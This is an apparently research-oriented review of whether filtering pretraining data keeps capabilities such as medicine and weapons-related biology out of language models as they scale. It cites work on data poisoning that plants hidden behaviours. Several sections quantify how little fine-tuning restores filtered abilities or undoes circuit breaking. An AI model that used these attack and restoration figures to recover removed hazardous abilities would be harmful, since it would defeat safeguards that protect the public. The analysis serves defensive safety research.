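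The figures in years depend heavily on the assumed rate of growth. If compute grew threefold a year, slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 would correspond to lags of about 3 and 8 years. Accounting for better training methods shortens the lags. The matching baseline uses the same methods as the filtered model, while a real model from two years earlier would have used older ones and got less out of the same compute. If compute grew fivefold a year and better methods also tripled the value of each FLOP every year, the lags would shrink to about 1.3 and 3.3 years.

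These lags measure how long ago unfiltered models had the same ability. How long filtered models will take to reach the ability of today's baseline depends instead on the catch-up ratio. If the filtered exponent is half the baseline's, a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a catch-up ratio of 900, which would take 4.2 years if compute grows fivefold a year. A slowdown of 7,000 would take 11 years.

Holding the ratio constant is convenient, but there are reasons to expect it to rise or fall with scale. Rathi and Radford's trend points to a larger slowdown at the frontier, though extrapolating it soon gives results that are hard to believe. If token removal stayed at the limit where filtered models learn nothing more about medicine, a model with two trillion parameters would be only as good at medicine as an unfiltered one with 22 million, despite training on everything else in the corpus. If scaling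 turns out to be U-shaped, as Rathi and Radford consider possible, the slowdown could shrink towards 1. They recommend extending the measurements beyond 7 billion parameters. Training a compute-optimal model of that size takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 85,000 times less than the run imagined here.

The filter might also work less well for a frontier model. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they note that labeling models with such a lead are harder to find as the trained model gets larger. A frontier developer would also use a different corpus and perhaps more tokens per parameter, and either change could alter both exponents.

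Even a correct figure for the matching baseline would describe only part of what the model can do. A filtered frontier model with the medical loss of a 24-billion-parameter baseline would still reason, write code and follow long documents like a frontier model. It could look up a medical paper with a search tool and make much better use of it than the small baseline could. Rathi and Radford also mention this possibility, but expect filtering to remain useful. A model that must work through an unfamiliar subject step by step produces a long written record of its reasoning, which gives a separate safety classifier more chances to recognise a dangerous request.

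## What happens to the material the filter misses as models grow?

If a filter's recall stays the same, the amount of forget-domain text it misses grows in proportion to the corpus. The table extends the earlier example of compute-optimal models, in which 1% of the corpus is forget-domain text and the filter catches 98% of that text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Missed tokens at 98% recall | Recall needed to hold missed text at 7 million tokens |
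|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 7 million | 98% |
| 18 billion | 360 billion | 72 million | 99.8% |
| 180 billion | 3.6 trillion | 720 million | 99.98% |

Missed text makes up 0.02% of the corpus in every row, and each model trains on one missed token for every 250 parameters. But more copies of a given passage get through as the corpus grows. Instructions that appear once in every 100 million tokens appear 360 times in the smallest corpus, and about 7 of those copies pass the filter. In the largest corpus, about 720 copies pass.

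The table assumes that the larger corpus is more of the same kind of text. A developer may have to add web pages that are harder to classify, which could lower the filter's recall. A developer who runs out of new text and repeats the old would also repeat the missed documents, giving the model more chances to learn them but no new facts.

### Does the share or the amount matter?

If how much a model learns from missed text depends on that text's share of the training data, a filter that works for a small model should work about as well for a large one. If it depends on the total amount of missed text, the filter's miss rate has to fall to a tenth of its previous value each time the corpus grows tenfold.

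Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to give the model a hidden behaviour, suggests that the amount of missed material matters more than its share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed hardly changed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues infer from this that larger models need increasingly accurate filters. The analogy is loose, though, because an attacker writes every document to teach the same behaviour, while missed medical text covers thousands of separate facts.

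Earlier research on factual knowledge also found that the number of documents matters. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question in two sets of factual questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those that had around 10,000.

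That is a gain of at least ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the gain were a steady ten points per tenfold increase, a filter that let through one document in fifty would lower accuracy by about 17 points, and a corpus ten times as large would restore about 10 of them, even without a larger model.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran what was in effect a filtering experiment. They retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting every document they had counted as relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on questions with few, because the original model could not answer those either. A test on a small model can therefore reveal little about whether a filter would keep rare facts out of a larger model, since the small model may not learn those facts even without the filter.

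The larger BLOOM models learned more rare facts from the same corpus, but accuracy improved slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as the size needed for competitive accuracy. Neither figure is a useful forecast, since the higher one is nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond their largest model.

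### Sudden learning

Learning can also be abrupt as models grow. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people and mixed them into the corpus of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture and tested them on completing facts such as a person's birthplace. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then quickly rose past 60%. That size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the mixture.

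The share of biographies in the training text had a similar threshold. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from them at shares of 10% to 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. These shares are far larger than any filter would miss, but they cover so many people that at 20%, each person's biography makes up about one token in 1.6 million.

More training did not help below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on data that was 20% biographies until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still close to zero. For a model of fixed size, even a large amount of text on a subject is not enough if it makes up too small a share of the training data.

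Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. To get the lowest overall loss, the model should use its capacity on whatever reduces the loss most, and a fact that comes up rarely is worth less than a general pattern of web text. A larger model has already learned the most valuable patterns, so rarer facts become worth storing. In theory, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall as a power of its size. To test this, they sorted 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of decreasing frequency and looked for the point at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The result was

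threshold frequency ∝ parameters^(−1.152).

A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. A compute-optimal corpus for that model has ten times as many tokens, so the number of appearances needed to learn a fact would fall by about 30%. This is an extrapolation, because the formula describes models trained for much longer than is compute-optimal. But it suggests how both answers could be right. At a given model size, a fact's share of the corpus determines whether the model learns it, but the required share falls so quickly with size that the required number of appearances stays nearly constant.

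The same formula estimates how much a filter delays the learning of a fact. A filter with 98% recall makes each fact 50 times as rare if it misses all facts equally often. The model must then be 50^(1/1.152), or about 30, times as large to learn the fact, which takes about 890 times the compute if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size.

| Recall | Mentions of a fact that remain | Increase in model size needed | Increase in compute needed |
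|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 7 times | 54 times |
| 98% | 1 in 50 | 30 times | 890 times |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 54 times | 3,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 400 times | 160,000 times |

These ratios do not depend on the model's size. If this were all that filtering did, the slowdown would be the same at every scale. The growth that Rathi and Radford measured must have another cause, perhaps that loss on medical text reflects much more than separate facts.

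A real filter will miss some facts more often than others. A classifier gives identical copies of a document the same score, so it misses all of them or none. This repetition can matter more than the total amount of missed text. In one test, Gu and colleagues kept 56% of the biographies, so each one they kept appeared more often, and a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. A million missed tokens that repeat one laboratory protocol could therefore teach a model more than a million missed tokens spread across many topics.

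Gu and colleagues expect less obvious jumps on real text than on invented biographies, which are unusually uniform, because real facts differ in difficulty. But they argue that each fact still has its own threshold. They found some support in three families of public models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. Using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears online, they found that larger models generally knew more obscure facts, though the rate of improvement differed between families. They also saw a sudden transition in a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. Their warning about using small models to choose training data also applies to filters, since a small model's results on a narrow subject may give little or no indication of how a larger model will do.

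### How much labelling errors cost

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors directly, in models with up to 521 million parameters. They flipped each label from their best classifier with a fixed probability, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, and trained a series of models at each level of noise. Before any flips, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate to about 19%.

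The slowdown fell as a power of the error rate:

slowdown = k × (error rate)^(−p),

where k and p are constants. Each additional error therefore does most harm when there are few to begin with. If p were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, raising the error rate from 11% to 12% would reduce the slowdown by 16%, while raising it from 40% to 41% would reduce it by 5%.

Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different forget domain. They trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed. Loss on Spanish dropped quickly once a few stories got through. This suggests that developers with a good filter still have much to gain from improving it. But the curve may not continue to much lower error rates. Rathi and Radford's measurements stop at an error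 rate of 11%, and their reference labels were produced automatically and contain mistakes.

Random flips are also milder than real classifier errors in one respect. They scatter the missed tokens, so the model trains on only an occasional word in a medical passage. A real classifier is more likely to miss whole passages, for instance because they use slang or come from an unfamiliar specialty. The model can then learn from coherent text on that part of the subject, even if the overall error rate is low.

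Some evidence suggests that poor labels matter more as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on coarser labels, giving each token the label of its sentence or document. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those based on token labels, but the gap grew with scale. They also set classifiers of varying quality to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and the more accurate classifiers made better filters.

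One remedy for a weak classifier is to lower its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford argue that this removes nearly all of the forget domain but leaves some of the other text, from which a large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects. In their experiment, stricter thresholds did bring models closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low non-medical loss as they grew, though they also reduced permitted abilities somewhat. But they varied the threshold of their best classifier, and a weak one might score some dangerous passages so low that no practical threshold would catch them.

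If a developer discovers a gap in the filter late in a training run, closing it will recover only part of the lost effect. As described earlier, starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. The models trained on all the medical text until then, so this is an extreme case of missed material. It differs from a filter that misses 40% of medical text throughout, because the filtered training that follows gives the model time to forget some of what it learned.

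### Confining missed text to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues' own method, selective gradient masking, published in December 2025, is designed to tolerate text the filter misses. The model trains on the forget domain, but the method is meant to confine what it learns there to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. In their main experiment, each layer processed text with 32 attention heads and 4,096 hidden units, and the deleted parameters belonged to one head and 64 hidden units per layer.

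Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain changes only the removable parameters. For a sample of text confidently labelled as harmless, the training program switches those parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. All other text, including any forget-domain text the classifier missed, can change every parameter. After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero.

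The method works only if missed text also mainly changes the removable parameters, and nothing in the method ensures this. Shilov and colleagues found signs that missed text does this. After labelled Spanish stories had established where the model stored Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories updated the removable parameters much more strongly, relative to their size, than English stories did. The difference between the two languages was much smaller in the parameters that remain after deletion.

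They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which were the most likely to contain missed biology. For any given loss on permitted subjects, selective gradient masking produced a higher loss on biology than either filter.

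Shilov and colleagues estimated that a baseline could match the filtered models' biology loss with 95% less compute for the weak filter and 96% less for the strict one, or slowdowns of about 20-fold and 25-fold. The strict filter's removal of three neighbouring subjects therefore added little to the slowdown, which suggests that most of the biology the model still learned came from elsewhere. For selective gradient masking, the estimate was 99% less compute, a slowdown of about 100-fold, but rounding alone allows anything from 67-fold to 200-fold. This estimate also requires extrapolation, since the smallest baseline used about 1/56 of the largest model's compute.

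To measure how much missed text still affects the parameters that remain, Shilov and colleagues define leakage. They first train ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, which shows how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. Then

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss ÷ Spanish tokens that the classifier missed.

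In one run, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.007. For models with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. Models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters leaked more at every level of missed text, but the paper shows their values only in a chart and does not state how many times lower leakage was in the largest model.

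This trend concerns leakage between parameters, which is how much of what the model learns from missed text ends up in the part the developer keeps. It does not show that larger models learn less from text that an ordinary filter misses. Filtering always has a leakage of 1 under this definition, because a filtered model trains on missed text exactly as an unfiltered model does.

Even for selective gradient masking, lower leakage does not necessarily mean less knowledge of the forget domain. Leakage is a share of the missed text, and the amount of missed text grows with the corpus. Between 8 million and 64 million parameters, the corpus grew about eightfold, so leakage had to fall by more than a factor of eight for the equivalent amount of Spanish to shrink. The removable part of the model also stayed the same size while the models grew, and the largest model was less than a third of the size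 of the smallest poisoned models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A decline in leakage over this range is encouraging for the method, but it is very weak evidence about frontier models.

### Could suppression reverse?

Rathi and Radford worry about U-shaped scaling, in which filtering loses its effect beyond a certain model size. Gu and colleagues' thresholds suggest one way this could happen.

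Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters can learn facts that appear at least once in every 100 million tokens, and that this threshold falls with model size as in their formula. A common fact appears once in 10 million tokens and a rare one once in a billion. The filter has a recall of 98% for both.

| | Baseline learns it at | Filtered model learns it at |
|---|---|---|
| Common fact | 140 million parameters | 4 billion parameters |
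| Rare fact | 7.4 billion parameters | 220 billion parameters |

At 1 billion parameters, only the baseline has learned the common fact and neither model has learned the rare one, so the filter appears to work perfectly. At 5 billion, both models have learned the common fact but still not the rare one, so the filter appears to do nothing. At 10 billion, the baseline has learned both facts and the filtered model only the common one, so the filter appears to work again.

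A subject as large as medicine always has rarer facts for the baseline to learn, so the baseline's average lead could persist or even grow while the filtered model learns one common fact after another. The average would show a reversal only once the baseline had little left to learn. But a dangerous skill may depend on only a few facts, and the filtered model could then catch up on it long before the change showed in average loss. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of research on rare knowledge, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) make the related complaint that current evaluation practices obscure how models behave on such knowledge.

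## Does filtering cost more in permitted abilities as compute grows?

Filtering slightly lowers small models' performance on permitted subjects, mostly on those closest to the forget domain. There is less evidence that the drop stays small at larger scales.

### The cost to biology

Rathi and Radford tested their models on two kinds of permitted text: biology papers and papers on a mix of other academic subjects. They plot the losses for every model size but give a compute slowdown only for medicine. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, they also report exam scores. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and did not affect scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Document filtering did about as well on all of these. The filtered models' answers to a set of general instructions were very slightly worse, but this result comes from a single random seed.

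The losses on biology papers probably reflect only part of the harm to permitted abilities. Rathi and Radford removed medical papers and tokens from the permitted test sets, and non-medical ones from the medical set. This keeps worse predictions of medical text from being counted as a loss of permitted abilities. If 5% of a test text were medical and a filtered model's loss on that part were 56% above the baseline's, its average loss would be about 2.8% higher even if it had lost nothing on permitted subjects. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that converts to a slowdown of 1.7. But removing medical text also removes passages where biology and medicine overlap. The overlap is large because Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes human physiology, virology, immunology, neurology and medical genetics.

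Near this boundary, the harm to permitted abilities could grow for the same reason that the medical slowdown does. If the filter removes most text on immunology, larger unfiltered models will learn more immunology and the filtered models will fall further behind. There is less reason to expect this in distant subjects. In the protein experiment, filtered and unfiltered models improved about equally on non-viral proteins, although the line between viral and non-viral proteins is much sharper than the one between medicine and biology.

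### What document filtering throws away

Rathi and Radford's document filter drops 18% of documents, and about half of the text in them is not medical. If these documents are of average length, the filter discards permitted text equal to 9% of the corpus. It also misses medical text, since at least 19% of all documents pass the filter even though more than a tenth of their tokens are medical. To remove every medical token by dropping documents, a developer would have to discard 77% of them, because only about 23% contain no medical tokens. Token filtering avoids most of this waste, and Rathi and Radford found that it raised the loss on biology less for the same increase in medical loss.

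If the developer does not replace the discarded text, losing permitted text equal to 9% of the corpus is roughly like losing 9% of the compute, a slowdown of about 1.1 on permitted subjects. This is because, in compute-optimal training, a small percentage change in the amount of text affects the loss about as much as the same percentage change in compute. The slowdown would be similar at every scale, because the share of permitted text removed depends on the corpus and the classifier rather than on compute. If the developer does replace the text, the filtered model trains on more permitted text than the baseline, which spends part of its training on medicine. The filtered model could therefore end up slightly ahead in subjects unrelated to medicine.

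Running the classifier also uses compute that could have gone into training, but the fraction it uses shrinks as models grow. Classifying a token takes the same compute regardless of which model later trains on it, while training on that token takes compute proportional to the model's parameter count.

Stricter filtering thresholds reduce permitted abilities more, though Rathi and Radford expect large enough models to make up for this by learning from the remaining text. That is plausible if the aim is to reach a given level of ability. But an unfiltered model of the same size also learns more from each example, and it has more text. Whether the gap between the two models narrows with scale depends on how much a large model would have gained from the discarded text.

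### Large models and low-quality text

Studies of quality filtering have measured what large models gain from discarded text. Quality filters remove pages that seem useless for training, such as spam and garbled text, whatever their subject. Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested whether these filters still help when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

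| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar filters | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents, minus duplicates and those with low quality scores | 2.1% |

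They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as necessary, and measured loss on three collections of cleaner text. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to match the first four filtered versions. With 330 million or more, it gave lower loss than all five after enough training, and larger models reached that point earlier. DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still gave lower loss when they increased that version to 100 million.

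The team then added junk, including web documents with their words shuffled. This made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except in the most extreme mixture, with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Mohri suggests that large models can still learn from which words appear together. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris".

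On larger samples, unfiltered text needed much more training to overtake RefinedWeb. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it did so after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, or ten passes through 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model showed no sign of reaching a crossover on the largest sample. Using results for models with up to 7 billion parameters, Mohri estimates that training on a full pool of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of the frontier run imagined earlier. Two methods of extrapolation gave similar answers, but both rely on the same measured crossovers, and the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample.

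*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar trend at much lower compute. The researchers ranked documents by their similarity to questions from standard benchmarks and kept only the top share. The best share rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³ FLOP. The 30% figure appears to be an extrapolation, because the roughly 500 models were trained with at most 10²² FLOP. The trend appeared even when models saw no text more than once, so a shortage of text cannot be the only cause, and larger models seem to benefit from greater variety.

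The best share to keep rose tenfold over a thousandfold rise in compute, so it grows roughly with the cube root of compute. At that rate, it would reach 100% near 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This does not conflict with Mohri's much higher estimate, because one of the study's two pools was a version of RefinedWeb, and keeping all of it would still leave out most of the raw web.

At the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest run, the same formula gives a best share to keep of about 5%. Models of this size can do well with most web text removed, so experiments on them may understate how much a strict capability filter would harm a frontier model's permitted abilities. The comparison is rough because Rathi and Radford's corpus of educational pages was already highly selected and probably contained less expendable text.

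### Why removing a subject is different

Mohri's large models did better without quality filters because they could use information that the filters would have discarded. This does not imply that large models can also overcome capability filtering, because a model trained on text without medicine does not have the medical information to use. A capability filter also has a different aim from a quality filter, since it succeeds by raising the loss on the subject it removes instead of lowering the loss on good general text. Mohri's finding is even consistent with a growing slowdown, since larger baselines would learn more from the medical text that the filtered models are not trained on.

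A simple theoretical model in Mohri's paper makes the difference clearer. It treats a large, well-trained language model as taking a vote among similar training examples, with the closest ones counting most. Filtering then changes the loss by

reduction in loss = −ln(p + (1 − p) × r),

where p is the weighted share of similar examples that support the right answer before filtering, and

r = share of wrong-answer examples kept ÷ share of right-answer examples kept.

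Filtering lowers the loss if r is below 1 and raises it if r is above 1. Suppose p is 0.9. A quality filter that keeps half of the right-answer examples and a quarter of the wrong-answer ones has an r of 0.5 and lowers the loss by only about 0.05. On a medical question, a capability filter might keep 2% of the right-answer examples and all the non-medical examples that vaguely resemble the question but point to another answer. That filter has an r of 50 and raises the loss by about 1.8.

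Mohri found some evidence that p is already high in Common Crawl. For questions on medical genetics, a keyword search found an average of 2.80 documents that supported the right answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. A quality filter can therefore gain little by removing errors, while a medical filter would remove many of the supporting documents. The theoretical model explains why the two filters have opposite effects, but it cannot predict the size of either effect because it leaves out anything a language model might infer from other subjects.

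In the target-matching study, selecting documents that resembled the benchmarks improved results on nine of ten tasks at every scale tested, across a thousandfold range of compute, but it weakened broader abilities. The subjects in the training text still affected what the models were good at, even though the larger models needed less filtering overall.

### Replacing the discarded text

The earlier estimate of a constant 1.1-fold slowdown assumes that filtering leaves the scaling exponent for permitted text unchanged. It may not, according to Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of a web corpus, and fitted a scaling law of the form

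loss = A × tokens^(−α) + B × parameters^(−β) + E,

where E is the loss floor. Changes to the data altered the exponents as well as the other constants, and stricter filtering did not consistently improve them. Removing offensive pages raised α, for example, but then removing garbled text lowered it. Which version of the corpus was best depended on the scale, so Ardalani and colleagues warn against choosing one from small experiments.

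The individual exponents are uncertain. A and α tended to rise and fall together, as did B and β, which can happen when several combinations fit the same measurements almost equally well. Also, none of the 23 versions removed a field of knowledge. But even a small change in the exponent could matter at frontier scale. The table applies the earlier formula for the slowdown's growth to permitted text.

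| Filtered models' exponent on permitted text | Change in slowdown across Rathi and Radford's series | Further change up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2% larger than the baseline's | 0.87 times | 0.75 times |
| Same as the baseline's | none | none |
| 2% smaller | 1.14 times | 1.3 times |
| 10% smaller | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |

With a baseline exponent of 0.05, the 2% reduction would widen the gap in loss by about 0.7% across Rathi and Radford's series. Random variation between training runs could hide a difference that small.

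Developers can limit the loss of permitted abilities by replacing the discarded text with other permitted text or by repeating what is left. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a small part of their filtered corpus, and their models matched the baseline's average score on four general benchmarks. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that, with suitable changes to the training method, up to ten passes through a heavily filtered dataset could beat a single pass through a dataset ten times as large, across several orders of magnitude of compute. Mohri's result does not contradict this, because it allows repeated passes through the larger dataset too.

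The largest models need so much text that repetition may already be necessary. The full version of DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, while a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion, or 5.3 passes through the dataset. If a capability filter removed another 18% of the text, the model would need 6.4 passes. Mohri cites earlier research that found diminishing returns after about four passes, so the extra repetition would somewhat weaken the model. A filter for a narrower forget domain that removed 2% of the text would raise the number of passes from 5.3 to only 5.4.

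The developer could also loosen the quality filter and fill the gap with lower-quality text, which Mohri's results suggest large models can use well. The developer would have to check this text for forget-domain content too, and messy pages may be harder to classify.

General text cannot make up for losses in a neighbouring subject. If a filter removes most immunology text, the developer needs other text on immunology and a classifier that can identify which of it is safe to keep. O'Brien and colleagues had the advantage of a published collection of about 20,000 papers labelled as related to biological threats and about 60,000 on general biology. Their filtered models showed no notable loss on ordinary biology questions, but they tested only one model size, so the experiment cannot show whether that would change with scale.

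## Does restoring the removed ability get easier as models grow?

As language models grow, restoring their ability in a filtered subject takes a smaller share of pretraining compute. The absolute amount of compute rises, but it has been tiny in every experiment so far.

The compute slowdown compares a filtered model with a smaller baseline and assumes both are trained from scratch, so it does not measure how hard it is to restore the removed ability. Someone who has the filtered model's parameters and the missing text can fine-tune the model on that text. The model has already learned grammar, general science and how articles are structured, so it only has to learn what the filter removed.

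Restoring the removed ability means fine-tuning the filtered model until it matches its baseline on the forget domain. Researchers often express the compute this takes as a share of pretraining compute. For a given model, that share is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens, because a token takes about the same compute in both stages.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

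Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on PubMed articles until the loss matched the baseline's. They did the same with models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that seems to disrupt a model's use of its medical knowledge rather than remove it.

As models grew, restoring the ability took a smaller share of pretraining compute for every method, and that share fell fastest for RMU, an unlearning method. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore grows with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to regain the ability, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many.

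The amount of training needed to restore the ability only loosely follows the slowdown. Token removal had a slowdown more than 200 times that of document filtering, but restoring the model took only about 9 times as many tokens (13 ÷ 1.5). *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) later found a smaller advantage of 2.2 times at 1.03 billion parameters in an experiment with a similar design. It used smaller models, different filtering thresholds and a different training algorithm.

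### The share falls but the cost rises

The compute needed to restore the ability can rise even as its share of pretraining compute falls. Doubling the size of a compute-optimal model quadruples its pretraining compute, so the absolute amount falls only if each doubling cuts the share by more than a factor of four.

Rathi and Radford show the shares only in a chart, but Glarou and Jaggi give the number of PubMed tokens for each model. The table adds the share and the compute, assuming 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

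| Parameters | Document filtering: tokens | Share of pretraining | FLOP | Token removal: tokens | Share of pretraining | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 0.0058% | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 160,000 | 0.0071% | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 0.0027% | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 180,000 | 0.0040% | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 0.0012% | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 180,000 | 0.0017% | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
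| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 230,000 | 0.0011% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

For document filtering, the share fell to about a twelfth while the compute rose sevenfold. Most of this fall comes from the larger models' longer pretraining, since the number of fine-tuning tokens barely changed. For token removal, the number of fine-tuning tokens rose slightly. Part of the increase at the largest model may come from a stricter filter, because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens for that model and 15% for the others.

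The token counts are surprisingly small. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a short novel, which is too little to learn medicine from. The fine-tuned model has probably picked up the style of PubMed articles and learned to expect medical words, while the baseline had no such fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model may therefore match the baseline's loss with much less of its medical knowledge.

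### A wider gap that closes faster

The slowdown can grow with scale while the removed ability also gets easier to restore. A larger filtered model falls further behind its baseline, so it has more to relearn, but it also learns more from each token of fine-tuning. In the medical experiments, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to restore the ability stayed nearly constant while pretraining grew.

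In the protein experiment, larger models needed more compute to regain the removed ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing viral sequences and tested them at intervals, so each compute figure is a range. On proteins from bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses, matching the baseline's loss took 0.29 to 0.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ at 650 million, and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. Larger models improved faster per step but started so much further behind that they needed more tokens overall.

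All of these models were pretrained on the same number of tokens, so longer pretraining could not have lowered the share. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the share grows with model size, contrary to Rathi and Radford. The standard approximation for training compute puts it at 0.10% to 0.16% for 150 million parameters, about 0.35% for 650 million, and 0.25% to 0.42% for 3 billion, so it may have stopped rising.

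The compute needed to restore performance also varied within the forget domain. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on the viruses that the team calls pathogens of concern took 1.2 to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a third of what bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses required. An average over the whole forget domain can therefore overstate the compute needed to restore performance on the viruses that matter most.

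Even a perfect filter would not determine how fast a model relearns a subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues this mathematically. If a filter removes every harmful sample, the trained parameters contain no information about those samples. But permitted text can still teach the model skills that support the harmful task, and the absence of information about the harmful samples does not limit how quickly later training can teach that task.

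Developers may be able to slow relearning directly. Glarou and Jaggi combined document filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered-out medical documents. At 113 million parameters, the model then needed 390,000 PubMed tokens to match the baseline, three times as many as with filtering alone. At 1.03 billion parameters, it needed 2.09 million, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, with almost no change in general loss. As a share of pretraining, the amount needed still fell from 0.017% to 0.010%, but much less than with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small in absolute terms, and they pretrained each model only once.

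### Dangerous biology at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues tested restoration on larger models and on a subject closer to the real concern. Both of their filters removed about 8.4% of documents from the main body of text. In the last stage of pretraining, the stronger filter removed 9.4% and the weaker one, which used the classifier at that stage, removed 5.0%. The classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

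They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they made two stricter versions. The first has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and does not show the model the options together. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

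The filtered models did worse than the baseline on the first version, as intended, but better than unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up. On the second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Neither filter noticeably reduced general ability.

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking once the models were fine-tuned. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards did. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

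The 305 million tokens are about 0.055% of the models' pretraining text, over 100 times the share that Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model needed to match its baseline. The choice of test probably explains some of the difference, because a model can lower its loss on medical articles by learning their style, while WMDP-Bio tests specific facts. But the two experiments also differ in subject, filter and model size. The protein models' ability to rank mutations also recovered with less compute than their loss did, so performance on tests of ability is not always harder to restore than loss.

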